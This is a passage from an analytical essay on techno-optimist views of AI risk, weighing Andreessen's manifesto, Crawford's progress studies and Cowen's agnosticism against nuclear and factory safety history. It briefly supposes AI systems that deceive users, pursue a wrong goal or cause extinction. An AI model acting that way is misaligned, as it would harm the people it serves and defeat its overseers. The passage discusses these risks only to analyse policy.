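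Andreessen's greatest fear is China. He thinks its government wants to use AI to control populations and that the West should race to stay ahead. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* (Guzman, 2023) reported part of his closing plan, in which companies should build AI as fast as they can, but governments should not let the largest of them achieve regulatory capture.

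More generally, the essay is inconsistent about how powerful AI is. When Andreessen describes its benefits, he calls it quite possibly the most important thing that civilisation has ever created and expects it to become "the control layer for everything in the world". When he describes its dangers, he treats it as a computer program like any other. If AI is going to control everything, a fault in it would matter far more than a fault in an ordinary program. One reader raised a similar objection in *Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's Why AI Will Save the World*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that Andreessen groups AI with technologies that turned out safe and then concludes that AI is safe too. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, also published a critical reply. Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter, according to *Techno-Optimist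 Manifesto*, an encyclopaedia article on the later essay.

### The manifesto and its enemies

Andreessen's argument in the manifesto starts from the claim that societies "grow or die". He writes that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth forever, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He relies on markets to determine which technologies are worth having. Like the e/acc founders, he bases this on Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge.

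Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. The other 98 per cent goes to everyone else, mostly as lower prices, and Andreessen concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. This is a strong argument against the view that new technology mainly enriches its owners. It is less informative about danger, since Nordhaus worked from profits and productivity, which do not measure harm to third parties. His figure is also an average over many past inventions, so it can't show that every new one is beneficial.

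Andreessen wants to combine intelligence and energy and "drive them both to infinity", until physical goods are as cheap as pencils and the Earth supports 50 billion people. He expects AI to prevent car crashes, pandemics and many other common causes of death. He does not object to a welfare state, which he thinks growth can pay for, but he believes a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals".

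The manifesto also lists enemies. One is a campaign of demoralisation that Andreessen says has gone on for sixty years under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Others are central planning, monopolies and credentialed experts. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but also that the people who hold these ideas suffer from bitterness and rage. Although the manifesto criticises risk management, its web page ends with a legal notice warning that investors in his firm's funds could lose their entire investment.

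In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) disputed Andreessen's description of his own manifesto. Andreessen had claimed to hold what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which takes people as they are and tests ideas by experience. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that more technology can solve every material problem. His firm has since pursued the same aims through proposed legislation and election spending, so Meyer seems to have been right that the manifesto was political too.

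Ezra Klein, who also wants more construction and cheaper energy, called the manifesto's outlook "reactionary futurism" in *The New York Times*. He thought it combined a love of new machines with nostalgia for a time when people were tougher. The text gives this reading some support. Andreessen adapts a passage about struggle and violent assault from Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's Futurist Manifesto of 1909. He also lists Marinetti, who later helped write the founding programme of Italian Fascism, among his patron saints. But the economic argument does not depend on these passages, so they are not a reason to reject it.

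### Whether delay is "a form of murder"

Andreessen's most serious accusation is that when people hold AI back, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". Murder normally means killing someone deliberately and without justification, and nearly everyone thinks this is worse than failing to save someone. A person who buys a holiday instead of mosquito nets for strangers may be acting badly, but no court would convict them of killing anyone. If Andreessen rejected this distinction, he would also have to call it murder when rich people spend money on anything except saving lives. Some effective altruists accept something close to this, but it would be an odd conclusion for someone who defends profit, as Andreessen does.

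Andreessen could make a better argument. Someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns is about as guilty as if he had pushed the swimmer in. Similarly, a government that stops a company from building a life-saving system is obstructing a rescue, which is worse than failing to help.

But it matters what the rescuer would do on the way. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver who is hurrying to save five people from the tide but finds one person trapped on the road. She thought the driver may not run over the one to reach the five. A police officer who stopped the driver would not be a murderer, even if the five drowned. If rushing AI exposes bystanders to a serious risk of death, a regulator who slows it is like the police officer. If it doesn't, the regulator is more like the man holding back the lifeguard. People therefore can't use the word "murder" to decide whether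 to slow AI until they agree on how dangerous AI is.

A short sum gives the amount of danger that would justify a delay. Suppose that delaying AI by a year costs $L$ lives, that extinction would kill all $N$ people now alive, and that the delay lowers the probability of extinction by $\Delta p$. The delay then saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

$$\Delta p > \frac{L}{N}$$

If delaying AI by a year leads to one million deaths in a world of eight billion people, the delay breaks even when it reduces the risk of AI killing everyone by 0.0125 percentage points, or one chance in 8,000. A ten-year delay that led to a million deaths a year would have to reduce the risk by 0.125 points. Andreessen might reply that a million is far too low. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so if AI abolished death on the day it arrived, the threshold for a one-year delay would be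 0.75 points.

Someone who believes Andreessen about the benefits of AI should still favour delaying it by a year for extra safety work if they think that would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Andreessen can reject this conclusion only because he thinks the risk is practically zero. His claim about lives saved therefore doesn't justify opposing the delay without his further claim that AI is incapable of wanting anything.

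The calculation is very crude, however, and including some of what it omits would strengthen the case for delay. It ignores everyone who might be born later, and if they count, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction justifies waiting a year. It also counts lives rather than years of life. If a cure adds ten years to a typical patient's life while extinction takes forty years from a typical person, the threshold falls to a quarter of what it was.

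Other omitted considerations favour speed. A delay may not reduce the risk, and could raise it if careful developers stop while reckless ones continue. The delay would then increase expected deaths both by postponing AI's benefits and by making a catastrophe more likely. Advanced AI might also prevent some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, and waiting leaves people exposed to that danger for longer.

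The hardest problem is that nobody can measure a change of a hundredth of a percentage point in the probability of something that has never happened. People can invent a tiny probability of disaster for almost any technology, and if eight billion lives are at stake, the calculation will favor delay. Andreessen is right to resist that way of arguing, but the estimates that worry people in AI safety are often several percentage points or more, and he can't dismiss those as too small. Economists have built fuller models of the trade-off, but those models also require an estimate of the risk.

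### Where the precautionary principle came from

Andreessen uses nuclear power as his historical evidence that caution kills. He wrongly claims that people invented the precautionary principle to stop the large-scale use of nuclear power. The term translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from a word for taking care in advance. West German officials developed the principle in the early 1970s as part of a general environmental policy, in which clean air was a major concern. The Federal Immission Control Act of 1974 requires operators of industrial plants to take precautions against pollution, even without proof that a particular plant does damage. In the 1980s, when the public feared that acid rain was killing German forests, the government set strict limits on sulphur emissions from large power stations, most of which burned coal. Countries around the North Sea then applied the principle to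 marine pollution, before governments adopted a version of it at Rio in 1992.

German nuclear law had its own precaution requirement, but it gives Andreessen's argument little support. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, a builder could obtain a licence only after taking the precautions that the current state of science and technology required. One of the act's stated purposes was to promote nuclear energy. When opponents challenged a planned reactor at Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1978 that citizens must accept the small risks that remain after such precautions.

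The dates don't fit the United States either. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and the phrase "precautionary principle" was rare in English until the late 1980s.

Andreessen could give up the claim about origins and still be right about the effect. American reactors have always needed government approval before they can operate. In the 1970s, the regulator began requiring operators to keep radiation as low as was reasonably achievable, on the assumption that even a very small dose does some harm. These requirements were precautionary, whatever people called them. Whether he is right about the effect depends on how much of the rise in the cost of reactors they caused.

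### Why American reactors became expensive

American reactors became more expensive as more were built, whereas most manufactured goods become cheaper. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined the construction costs of 107 American plants. They calculated a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total capacity doubles, of −115 per cent, which means that each doubling multiplied the cost by about 2.15. Costs rose within each of the four most widely built standard designs, so the increase was not simply the result of utilities moving to grander ones. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

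They divided the cost of one common design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72 per cent of the increase. These cover engineering offices, supervisors, temporary buildings and other support for construction, as opposed to the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself. The Department of Energy's 1988 explanation, much of which supports Andreessen, included a rapid spread of safety rules, work that crews had to redo when requirements changed, managers preoccupied with inspections, and the low morale that resulted.

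However, rules were only part of the problem. Eash-Gates and colleagues looked more closely at the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed roughly 30 per cent of the increase to safety staff and inspections slowing work on site, and another 30 per cent to research and development, which included a new design with a much thicker steel shell. The remaining 40 per cent or so came from workers becoming less productive for other reasons. In a survey at six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours and blamed missing materials and tools for 27 per cent of the lost time, which seems to reflect bad management more than excessive caution.

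The 30 per cent figure covers only the direct costs of one building, which made up 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. It is probably too low as a measure of everything done for safety, because the thicker shell was partly a safety measure and regulation may have indirectly caused some of the low morale. Nobody has produced a reliable equivalent for whole plants. *Nuclear Power*, Van Doren's review of the study, emphasised falling productivity in installing materials. Van Doren works at the libertarian Cato Institute and has no obvious reason to excuse regulators.

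Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all the reactors ever built. According to their summary, Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the steep American increase was an outlier. Costs elsewhere rose more slowly, and in South Korea they fell continuously, which suggests that reactors are not expensive by nature. The Korean programme began with large imported designs, and a single utility owns and operates every plant. In Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus blames the American increase on the aftermath of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when about a third of the American fleet was still under construction.

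Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, criticized this work on several points. Lovering and her co-authors had used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if a plant were built in one night. Interest adds a lot to the cost of projects that take a decade. Suppose a utility spends $5 billion in equal yearly amounts at 8 per cent interest. By the time the plant opens, the total is about $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and about $8.2 billion if it takes twelve, although the overnight cost is $5 billion in both cases.

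The critics also distrusted the data. For France, Lovering's team had relied on an official audit that put the total at €73 billion, while Koomey and colleagues counted €106 billion by including interest and engineering costs that had been left out. The Korean figures came from the national utility and had not been independently audited. The critics argued that costs had risen in the modern era in every country in the dataset except South Korea. They agreed that Three Mile Island led to stricter rules and higher costs, but pointed out that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before the accident.

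The critics are right that investors have to pay interest, but regulation can add to that interest by slowing construction. Cancellations began before 1979, but safety rules were already multiplying by then, so the timing doesn't rule out regulation as a cause. Utilities in the 1970s also faced high interest rates and much slower growth in demand for electricity, which gave them less reason to finish reactors. Together, the studies suggest that safety regulation, especially rules that changed during construction, was one substantial cause of the American decline, but they don't support Andreessen's claim that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" nuclear power.

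### The cost of closing reactors in Germany

His claim that abandoning nuclear power was deadly has better evidence. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government decided to close all seventeen of the country's reactors by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, prices and power-plant output, then used it to estimate how much each German power station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open.

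Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists estimated the cost to Germany at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) repeats their estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* puts the cost of the added pollution at $8.7 billion, or about $7.9 million per death. Even the highest estimates of what Germany gained from fewer accidents and less nuclear waste were far below $12 billion.

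These numbers come from a working paper. In the peer-reviewed version, Jarvis and the same colleagues (2022) estimate the total cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, so the figure of 1,100 deaths, which people still quote, may be too high. They still conclude that a policymaker would have to overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident considerably to think the closures worthwhile. In a footnote to the working paper, they mention a similar finding from Japan, where electricity prices rose after reactors closed, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather.

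This is good evidence that fear of a dramatic accident can lead a country to accept more deaths from a less dramatic cause. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) notes that 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people remember Chernobyl, and that no one can trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular coal plant. But Germany bowed to public pressure and closed working reactors whose condition had not changed, so its case doesn't show what would have happened if countries had built more reactors under looser rules. It is also a poor example of deaths from delay alone, because pollution from coal plants kills people directly.

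### Reforming the nuclear regulator

American politicians of both parties have come to think that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, gave too little weight to the benefits of nuclear power. Congress created the commission in the 1970s to take over safety regulation from an agency that also promoted nuclear power. In 2024 the ADVANCE Act passed both chambers by large majorities, and President Biden signed it that July. The act cut fees for applicants with advanced designs and required the commission to rewrite its mission statement to commit it to licensing reactors efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy.

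President Trump went further in May 2025, ordering the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation is harmful, and to finish a complete revision of its rules by November 2026. In June 2025 he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Critics worry that an agency under this much pressure will approve unsafe designs, and that the public will trust its decisions less. Supporters could point to TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, for which the commission's staff finished the safety review in December 2025, about a year and a half after accepting the application.

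Neither the act nor the order abolishes the licence. A company must still satisfy the commission that its reactor is safe before running it. They change how quickly the commission decides and how much weight it gives to the benefits. These changes are much milder than Andreessen's advice to "jettison" precaution. They may also reduce costs less than their supporters hope. A quick licence shortens the wait before construction, but it doesn't speed up the concrete work. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that concrete work at the two most recent American projects went eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's planning guidelines assumed.

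### How far the comparison with AI goes

The history of nuclear power is a useful warning about AI regulators. An official who approves something that later kills people will probably face an inquiry, while one who blocks something that would have saved people usually won't, since nobody can identify the victims. Officials therefore have much more reason to add rules than to remove them. An AI regulator would have the same incentives unless its founding law required it to consider the harm caused by delay. Changing rules halfway through a project is also particularly expensive, which is an argument for settling AI safety requirements early.

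The comparison is weaker when it comes to what happens without the technology. When Germany closed reactors, it burned more coal, and doctors already knew roughly how many people coal smoke kills. There is no similar measure of the harm from slowing AI, because nobody knows whether a future system would have cured the diseases that people would keep dying of.

Nuclear power and AI also differ in their worst cases. A reactor accident can kill many people and make a region uninhabitable, but the rest of the world survives and can learn from it, as engineers did after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. People in AI safety fear an accident that would leave no survivors to learn from it. If such an accident is possible, a good record with earlier technologies is little comfort. Nuclear power's good safety record also isn't evidence that regulation was unnecessary, because Western reactors operated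 under strict regulation and nobody knows how safe a loosely regulated industry would have been.

Nuclear power and AI also differ in the cost of adapting to new rules. A utility that learns of a new rule halfway through building a reactor may have to tear out finished concrete while paying interest on billions of dollars. An AI developer can often add a test or safeguard to an existing model at much lower cost. However, nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, whereas an inspector can shut down an unsafe reactor.

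Andreessen has been inconsistent in comparing AI to nuclear technology. In an essay that a16z published in June 2023, he argued that governments cannot control AI because it is "math and code", not a rare physical material like plutonium. Four months later, he used nuclear power as an example of what happens when governments control a technology too much. He may be right that governments cannot control ordinary software, but the most advanced models depend on scarce chips in very large data centres, which, like power stations, are hard to hide.

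## Progress studies: safety as a part of progress

Jason Crawford, like Andreessen, argues from the history of technology, but he draws a different lesson about safety. He thinks people made dangerous inventions safe through engineering, law and management, and he counts that work as progress. He can therefore take the dangers of AI seriously and still oppose most plans that would require developers to get government permission. The movement he speaks for began with a question about how discoveries happen and took up safety later.

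### The essay of 2019

"We Need a New Science of Progress", by Collison and Cowen, opens with William Barton Rogers, who published his plan for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1861. Rogers and other American reformers studied the success of German universities, then founded or rebuilt many of the best universities in the United States. Collison and Cowen wanted people to deliberately study and improve institutions in this way again.

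Advocates of progress studies based their case on compound growth. If discoveries raise living standards by 1 per cent a year, children will be 35 per cent better off than their parents by the time they grow up. At 3 per cent a year, they will be about two and a half times as well off. Even a small improvement in how a society makes discoveries is worth a lot if it lasts.

They proposed comparing places and institutions, asking why Silicon Valley grew up in California and not in Japan or Boston, and why German and Central European science was so strong in the early twentieth century. They also wanted narrower comparisons that a funder could act on. They cited a study that found that long-term grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute made promising scientists 96 per cent more likely to produce breakthrough work. They also pointed out that in 1980 the National Institutes of Health gave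 twelve times as much money to scientists under 40 as to those over 50, and that by 2019 the older group received five times as much as the younger. Hardly anyone had examined whether this was an improvement. Such comparisons depend on how well the groups are matched, because a foundation that picks promising people will appear to produce good science whatever its rules are.

Collison and Cowen compared the new field to medicine rather than biology because they wanted it to promote progress as well as understand it. Lady Science's *Progress Studies and other Merry-Go-Rounds* accused the two men of writing in circles. Critics on Twitter complained that they had ignored earlier work, and Cowen replied to them on Marginal Revolution, pointing out that the short essay discussed such work in at least nine paragraphs. Collison and Cowen also hardly considered side effects, which is a more serious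 gap given their comparison with medicine. They listed climate change among the problems still to solve but did not discuss AI, or how a society should handle an invention that might do great harm.

### How American factories became safe

Crawford, a former software engineer and startup founder, now runs a nonprofit, the Roots of Progress Institute. In *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, published by The Roots of Progress, he draws mainly on the economist Mark Aldrich's work to describe how American factories became much less dangerous in the early twentieth century.

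Mechanised factories made workers more productive but also put them next to exposed gears, high-pressure boilers and molten metal. Aldrich estimates that each additional horsepower per worker raised the injury rate by as much as 3 per cent. In the year from July 1906, accidents at work killed 526 people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, 195 of them in steel mills.

Both managers and workers blamed accidents on carelessness. This attitude came from craft workshops, where a man with hand tools mostly endangered himself. In a factory, someone could start a machine without knowing that a repairman was working on it. An injured worker had to sue his employer for compensation, and he lost if he had been negligent in any way, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if the danger was a normal part of the job. Only about one in eight of those who sued received anything.

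In 1910 the reformer Crystal Eastman published a survey of every death and hospital case in Allegheny County over that year. She concluded that the employer's will to prevent accidents mattered most. Around the same time, American states began to adopt workers' compensation, which Germany had introduced in 1884 and Britain in 1897. Under this system the employer pays a fixed amount for any injury at work, whoever was at fault, and the worker gives up the right to sue. The US Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas* dates the first state system to Wisconsin in May 1911 and counts 46 jurisdictions with such laws by 1921.

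The cost of a fatal accident to a company rose from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand, and insurance premiums rose as much as fivefold. Companies responded by hiring safety engineers, who put guards on machines, added locks that kept a machine from starting without its guard, and redesigned levers so that an accidental bump turned the power off. Insurers inspected factories and spread good practice from one client to another. In steel, injuries fell from 80.8 per million hours worked in 1907 to 9.7 in 1939. Lower staff turnover and shorter hours account for part of such declines. After allowing for both, Aldrich credited safety work with a reduction of 3.7 per cent a year between 1926 and 1945, enough to halve the rate.

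Crawford concludes that lawmakers did better by putting a price on injuries than by writing detailed rules. Aldrich describes laws that went out of date soon after they passed. Silvestre's *Improving Workplace Safety in the Ontario Manufacturing Industry, 1914–1939* found a similar pattern in Canada, where safety standards and factory inspection failed to reduce accidents, while compensation law gave employers a reason to invest in safety. But most American states had fewer than one inspector for every thousand workshops, so their record is weak evidence about what a well-staffed inspectorate could do.

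The history of factory safety doesn't support every techno-optimist belief. Crawford calls his movement "Hayekian", meaning that it trusts many people trying things more than it trusts central planning, yet he found that factory safety came from the top. Workers in the building and coal trades held more than 50,000 strikes in the last two decades of the nineteenth century, and only eleven were directly about safety. Some workers resisted the new equipment. State commissions that studied compensation laws found that most employers favoured them, so a rule that industry supports can still serve the public.

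Liability suits some dangers from AI better than others. Factory accidents were frequent, easy to trace and small enough for a company to pay for, and an insurer that had covered thousands of injuries could set a sensible premium. The same approach could work when an AI agent deletes a customer's records or gives bad medical advice. But suppose a company worth $1 trillion builds a system whose failure would do $10 trillion of damage. Its owners can lose only a tenth of that, so they have too little reason to prevent it. If the failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to make a claim. People who fear that outcome need rules that apply before the accident, which are the kind Crawford most distrusts.

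### Fragile progress

He distrusts them partly because he considers progress fragile. He argues that most inventive periods in history were short and that the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. He believes technological and economic progress has slowed over the last fifty years or so, and he blames much of this on public attitudes. He thinks effective altruists assume progress is almost unstoppable, so that even their full effort might slow it only enough to gain a decade or two to prevent extinction. If progress is as fragile as he thinks, a pause meant to last a year could do damage for much longer.

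Crawford does not want to revive the nineteenth-century faith in progress. In *Why do we need a new philosophy of progress?* he calls it naive and argues that it fell apart after 1914 because it could not answer the challenges of the twentieth century. On this account, technologists who dismiss real dangers also put progress at risk, because the public will turn against them when something goes wrong.

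His replacement is *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book he published online in instalments. Crawford finished it in October 2025 with a chapter called "The Progress Agenda", and MIT Press is to publish a revised version. The "humanist" in the title separates him from the founders of e/acc, who profess no particular loyalty to biological life. He measures progress by human life and wellbeing. Foresight Institute's *Jason Crawford on How Technology Expands Human Choice and Control* describes his attitude as "solutionism", an optimism that admits risks and sets out to solve them. For example, he wants people to aim to control the climate, with a kind of thermostat for the Earth, rather than only to stop it changing. Andreessen, by contrast, put "risk management" on his list of enemies.

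Chapter 8 is about AI. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Crawford says AI will let people do far more of what they want. He expects humans to move up into management, directing AI systems that do the work, and eventually into something more like governance. This is an attractive picture, but managers need staff who follow instructions and report honestly on their work. Alignment researchers are trying to make advanced AI do this, and Crawford's forecast depends on their success.

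### Unknown unknowns and rough forecasts

The 2024 email exchange between Collier and Crawford in the magazine *Asterisk* is the clearest record of how far progress studies and effective altruism differ on AI. Much of it concerns Crawford's appeal to Knightian uncertainty, in which people don't know the odds. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this in 1921 from risk, in which people know the odds, as in roulette. Crawford argues that there are too many "unknown unknowns" for anyone to state p(doom), the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

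Clara Collier, who edits *Asterisk*, shared his distrust of such figures, partly because people who discuss p(doom) often mean different things by it. One person may mean extinction, while another means humans living comfortably but confined to Earth by AIs that rule them. But she found it useful to build a model even when she threw away the answer, because doing so made her check her instincts against facts. She still thought people could make rough near-term forecasts about AI. Someone who holds instead that the case against catastrophe is overwhelming is making a claim about the evidence and would have to defend it.

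Crawford's later writing supports Collier. In March 2026, Crawford predicted that teams of AI agents would be able to work like a complete software company within "a year or so". He extended a recent trend a short way, which is the kind of prediction Collier had said was possible. Forecasting a catastrophe is harder than forecasting better software, but forecasts of what AI will be able to do are a large part of the argument about danger.

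Knightian uncertainty doesn't favour going ahead either. Some decision theorists advise people who can't assign probabilities to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If building advanced AI could lead to extinction, that rule could easily lead to a ban. Crawford would reject the ban, and could reply that a world without advanced AI might also end badly, such as through a pandemic. But he would then be roughly comparing how likely the two disasters are.

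Crawford accepts testing before release, stronger defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, and responsible scaling policies, which are companies' commitments to tighten safeguards. He also wants models to be monitored while people use them. He rejects approval agencies and licences for training runs, computing clusters or the chips themselves. He also rejects a worldwide system to track chips, which he thinks would require frightening surveillance.

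His model was Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that began testing electrical parts, firefighting equipment and building materials in the 1890s. Crawford credited its engineers and their standards with much of the decline in fires. He saw METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, as a possible equivalent for AI. But insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories and could charge more for a building that ignored its standards. AI testers have no comparable way to put pressure on developers, and Crawford did not explain who would make a reluctant company submit to tests. Collier was more open to regulators and cited aviation as an industry that had benefited from competent ones.

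They were closer on nuclear power. Collier called American overregulation of it a terrible mistake and worried that people in AI safety might cause another, because those who raise an alarm can't control how strongly the public reacts. Both also wanted far-UVC lamps, which kill germs in indoor air. Collier wanted them in case of an engineered pandemic, and had guessed that people in Crawford's movement would want them because ordinary coughs and colds reduce productivity. Two days later, Crawford gave that reason on Twitter.

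### Whose welfare, and which history

Crawford and Collier also disagree about ethics. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in a nearby pond should give up as much to save a distant child. Crawford thinks it would be monstrous to let the nearby child drown, but he accepts no such duty to the distant poor. He calls his view a kind of enlightened egoism and wants progress for himself and the people he cares about. Collier is an altruist and, more or less, a utilitarian. She estimates that the best global health charities save about one life for every $3,000, so anyone who spends that money on research instead has to expect it to do more good.

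This explains their different approaches to funding better than it explains their views on AI. In Crawford's caricature, effective altruists fund whatever has the best number in a spreadsheet, while his own side looks for brilliant people with crazy ideas. On AI, Collier does not accept longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future, and worries because of what may happen within decades. An egoist who expects to be alive then has the same reason to worry. According to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), Cowen said in a talk at the University of St Andrews that it was an interesting question why effective altruism had intertwined fear of AI with the fight against malaria.

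Collier often hears members of the progress movement praise the 1950s, with their industrial laboratories and great public projects. But she points out that electrification, cars, plastics and radio mostly date from between the 1880s and about 1930, when people were often frightened by how fast their lives were changing. She suspects that the optimism of the 1950s came from stability. If so, societies will usually be anxious during rapid progress, and Crawford may be wrong to treat public fear of technology as a sign of decline. He answered that he wanted an active optimism, in which people choose to work on problems, and that he was as wary of complacent optimism as she was.

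### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Tyler Cowen has even less faith in forecasts than Crawford. Cowen (2023) claimed in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, The Free Press's reprint of his March 2023 blog post, that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which their country was dominant, they were physically safe, and technology did not change radically. He wrote that AI would end the period without radical technological change, and that the other two conditions might soon end as well, depending on events in Ukraine and Taiwan. Noah Smith (2023), an economics blogger, admired the post but thought that radical technological change had been under way for more than a decade.

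Cowen then argued that nobody can foresee where such a change will lead. Printing made modern science possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea that either would happen. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific future, including extinction, as unlikely. He warned that people who argue about AI for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than the many things that hold a society together.

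Some people compared developing AI to boarding a plane with no idea whether it could land. He replied that staying on the ground was not an option, because the old stability was ending anyway and people should at least get some benefit from the disruption. He thought AI could help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership. If the United States waited, he argued, it might face a Chinese version of the alignment problem instead, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement. He supported alignment research and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

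The blogger Scott Alexander called this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he looked for a better argument in Cowen's post and rejected three candidates.

The first argument is that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the starting estimate of the risk should be very low. Alexander answered that someone could equally start from the human family tree, in which more intelligent species repeatedly replaced their predecessors. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, so its chance is about 1 per cent. Alexander imagined a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching the Earth. The aliens might be traders, missionaries or scientists, but thinking of more harmless reasons for their visit doesn't make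 it any safer. The third is that a danger without proof counts as zero. Alexander recalled early assurances that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people, made before anyone had done the study.

Alexander estimated a 33 per cent chance of human extinction from AI and challenged Cowen to give his own figure. He was right that uncertainty doesn't make anything safe. But he also claimed that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, and this rule has the same flaw as counting futures. Someone who knows nothing about a ball's colour would have to give 50 per cent each to red, blue and green, which adds up to more than 100 per cent. A person needs evidence about how AI systems behave to justify an estimate of either 33 per cent or 1 per cent.

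Some of that evidence is available without predicting the whole future. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI* pointed out that engineers can tell that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society over a century. Similarly, researchers can find out whether a particular model deceives its users, even though nobody knows what AI will do to politics.

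Alexander's objection does not refute Cowen's point about stasis, but that point proves less than Cowen wanted. Even if great change is certain, people can still affect how quickly they build AI and how much they test it first. Cowen also predicted that the good would considerably outweigh the bad and that countries would not cooperate, though he had said nobody could make such forecasts. His historical examples are less reassuring than they seem, because nobody would be alive to look back on an invention that had killed everyone.

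According to the episode description that Cowen reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued in May 2023 that those who fear AI must make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state for the sake of an uncertain risk. It is reasonable to demand a convincing case from anyone who proposes a drastic law, but this doesn't answer Alexander, who was asking for Cowen's own estimate and the reasons for it.

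### What changed by 2026

The movement has no agreed policy on AI, and its members disagree about the role of the state more broadly. Nearly all want more housing, faster permits and more skilled immigration. The more libertarian members mostly want to remove rules, while the supply-side progressives also want government to invest, as it did in Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that sped COVID-19 vaccines into production. Cowen, a libertarian who also wants a capable state, doesn't fit neatly into either group. Crawford (2025), in *Links and short notes, 2025-12-19*, estimated that the progress and abundance movements overlap by 80 to 90 per cent, and described abundance as more concerned with Washington policy and progress as more interested in culture and ambitious technology.

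AI was a prominent topic at their second annual conference, in 2025. Cowen interviewed Sam Altman there, and a series of talks titled "AI Protopia" presented ideas for how AI could improve the world. The Roots of Progress scheduled the next conference for 8 to 11 October 2026 in Berkeley.

Between 2024 and early 2026 Crawford became much more impressed by what AI can do, but his views on its danger and on what governments should do about it hardly changed. After six weeks of building software with an AI coding agent, he wrote in March 2026 that it was now impossible not to see that AI would change the world. In The Roots of Progress' *Links and short notes, 2026-02-20* (2026), he discussed research by Anthropic suggesting that powerful AI might fail incoherently, in ways that resemble industrial accidents, more often than by pursuing a wrong goal. He agreed that people had underrated such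 accidents, which are also the kind his factory history deals with. But he doubted that the finding would hold as AI becomes more coherent, and he did not think the older fear of AI pursuing a wrong goal was "any less worrying than before".

He also still preferred strengthening society to restricting developers. Under the heading "AI regulation that kills creativity", he reprinted a complaint by Dean Ball, a former fellow of his institute, about a proposed New York law. The law would have required estate agents who use AI to carry out an annual impact assessment. Ball argued that such laws often burden the people who use AI rather than the companies that develop it.

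Cowen had less to revise, because he had predicted upheaval in 2023. Consistent with that forecast, Cowen and Balwit (2025), in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, predicted both an age of flourishing and a crisis over what it means to be a person. When Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in early February 2026, Cowen wrote that it would "go down as some kind of turning point". He was referring to what AI could do, which does not necessarily mean he feared it more than before.

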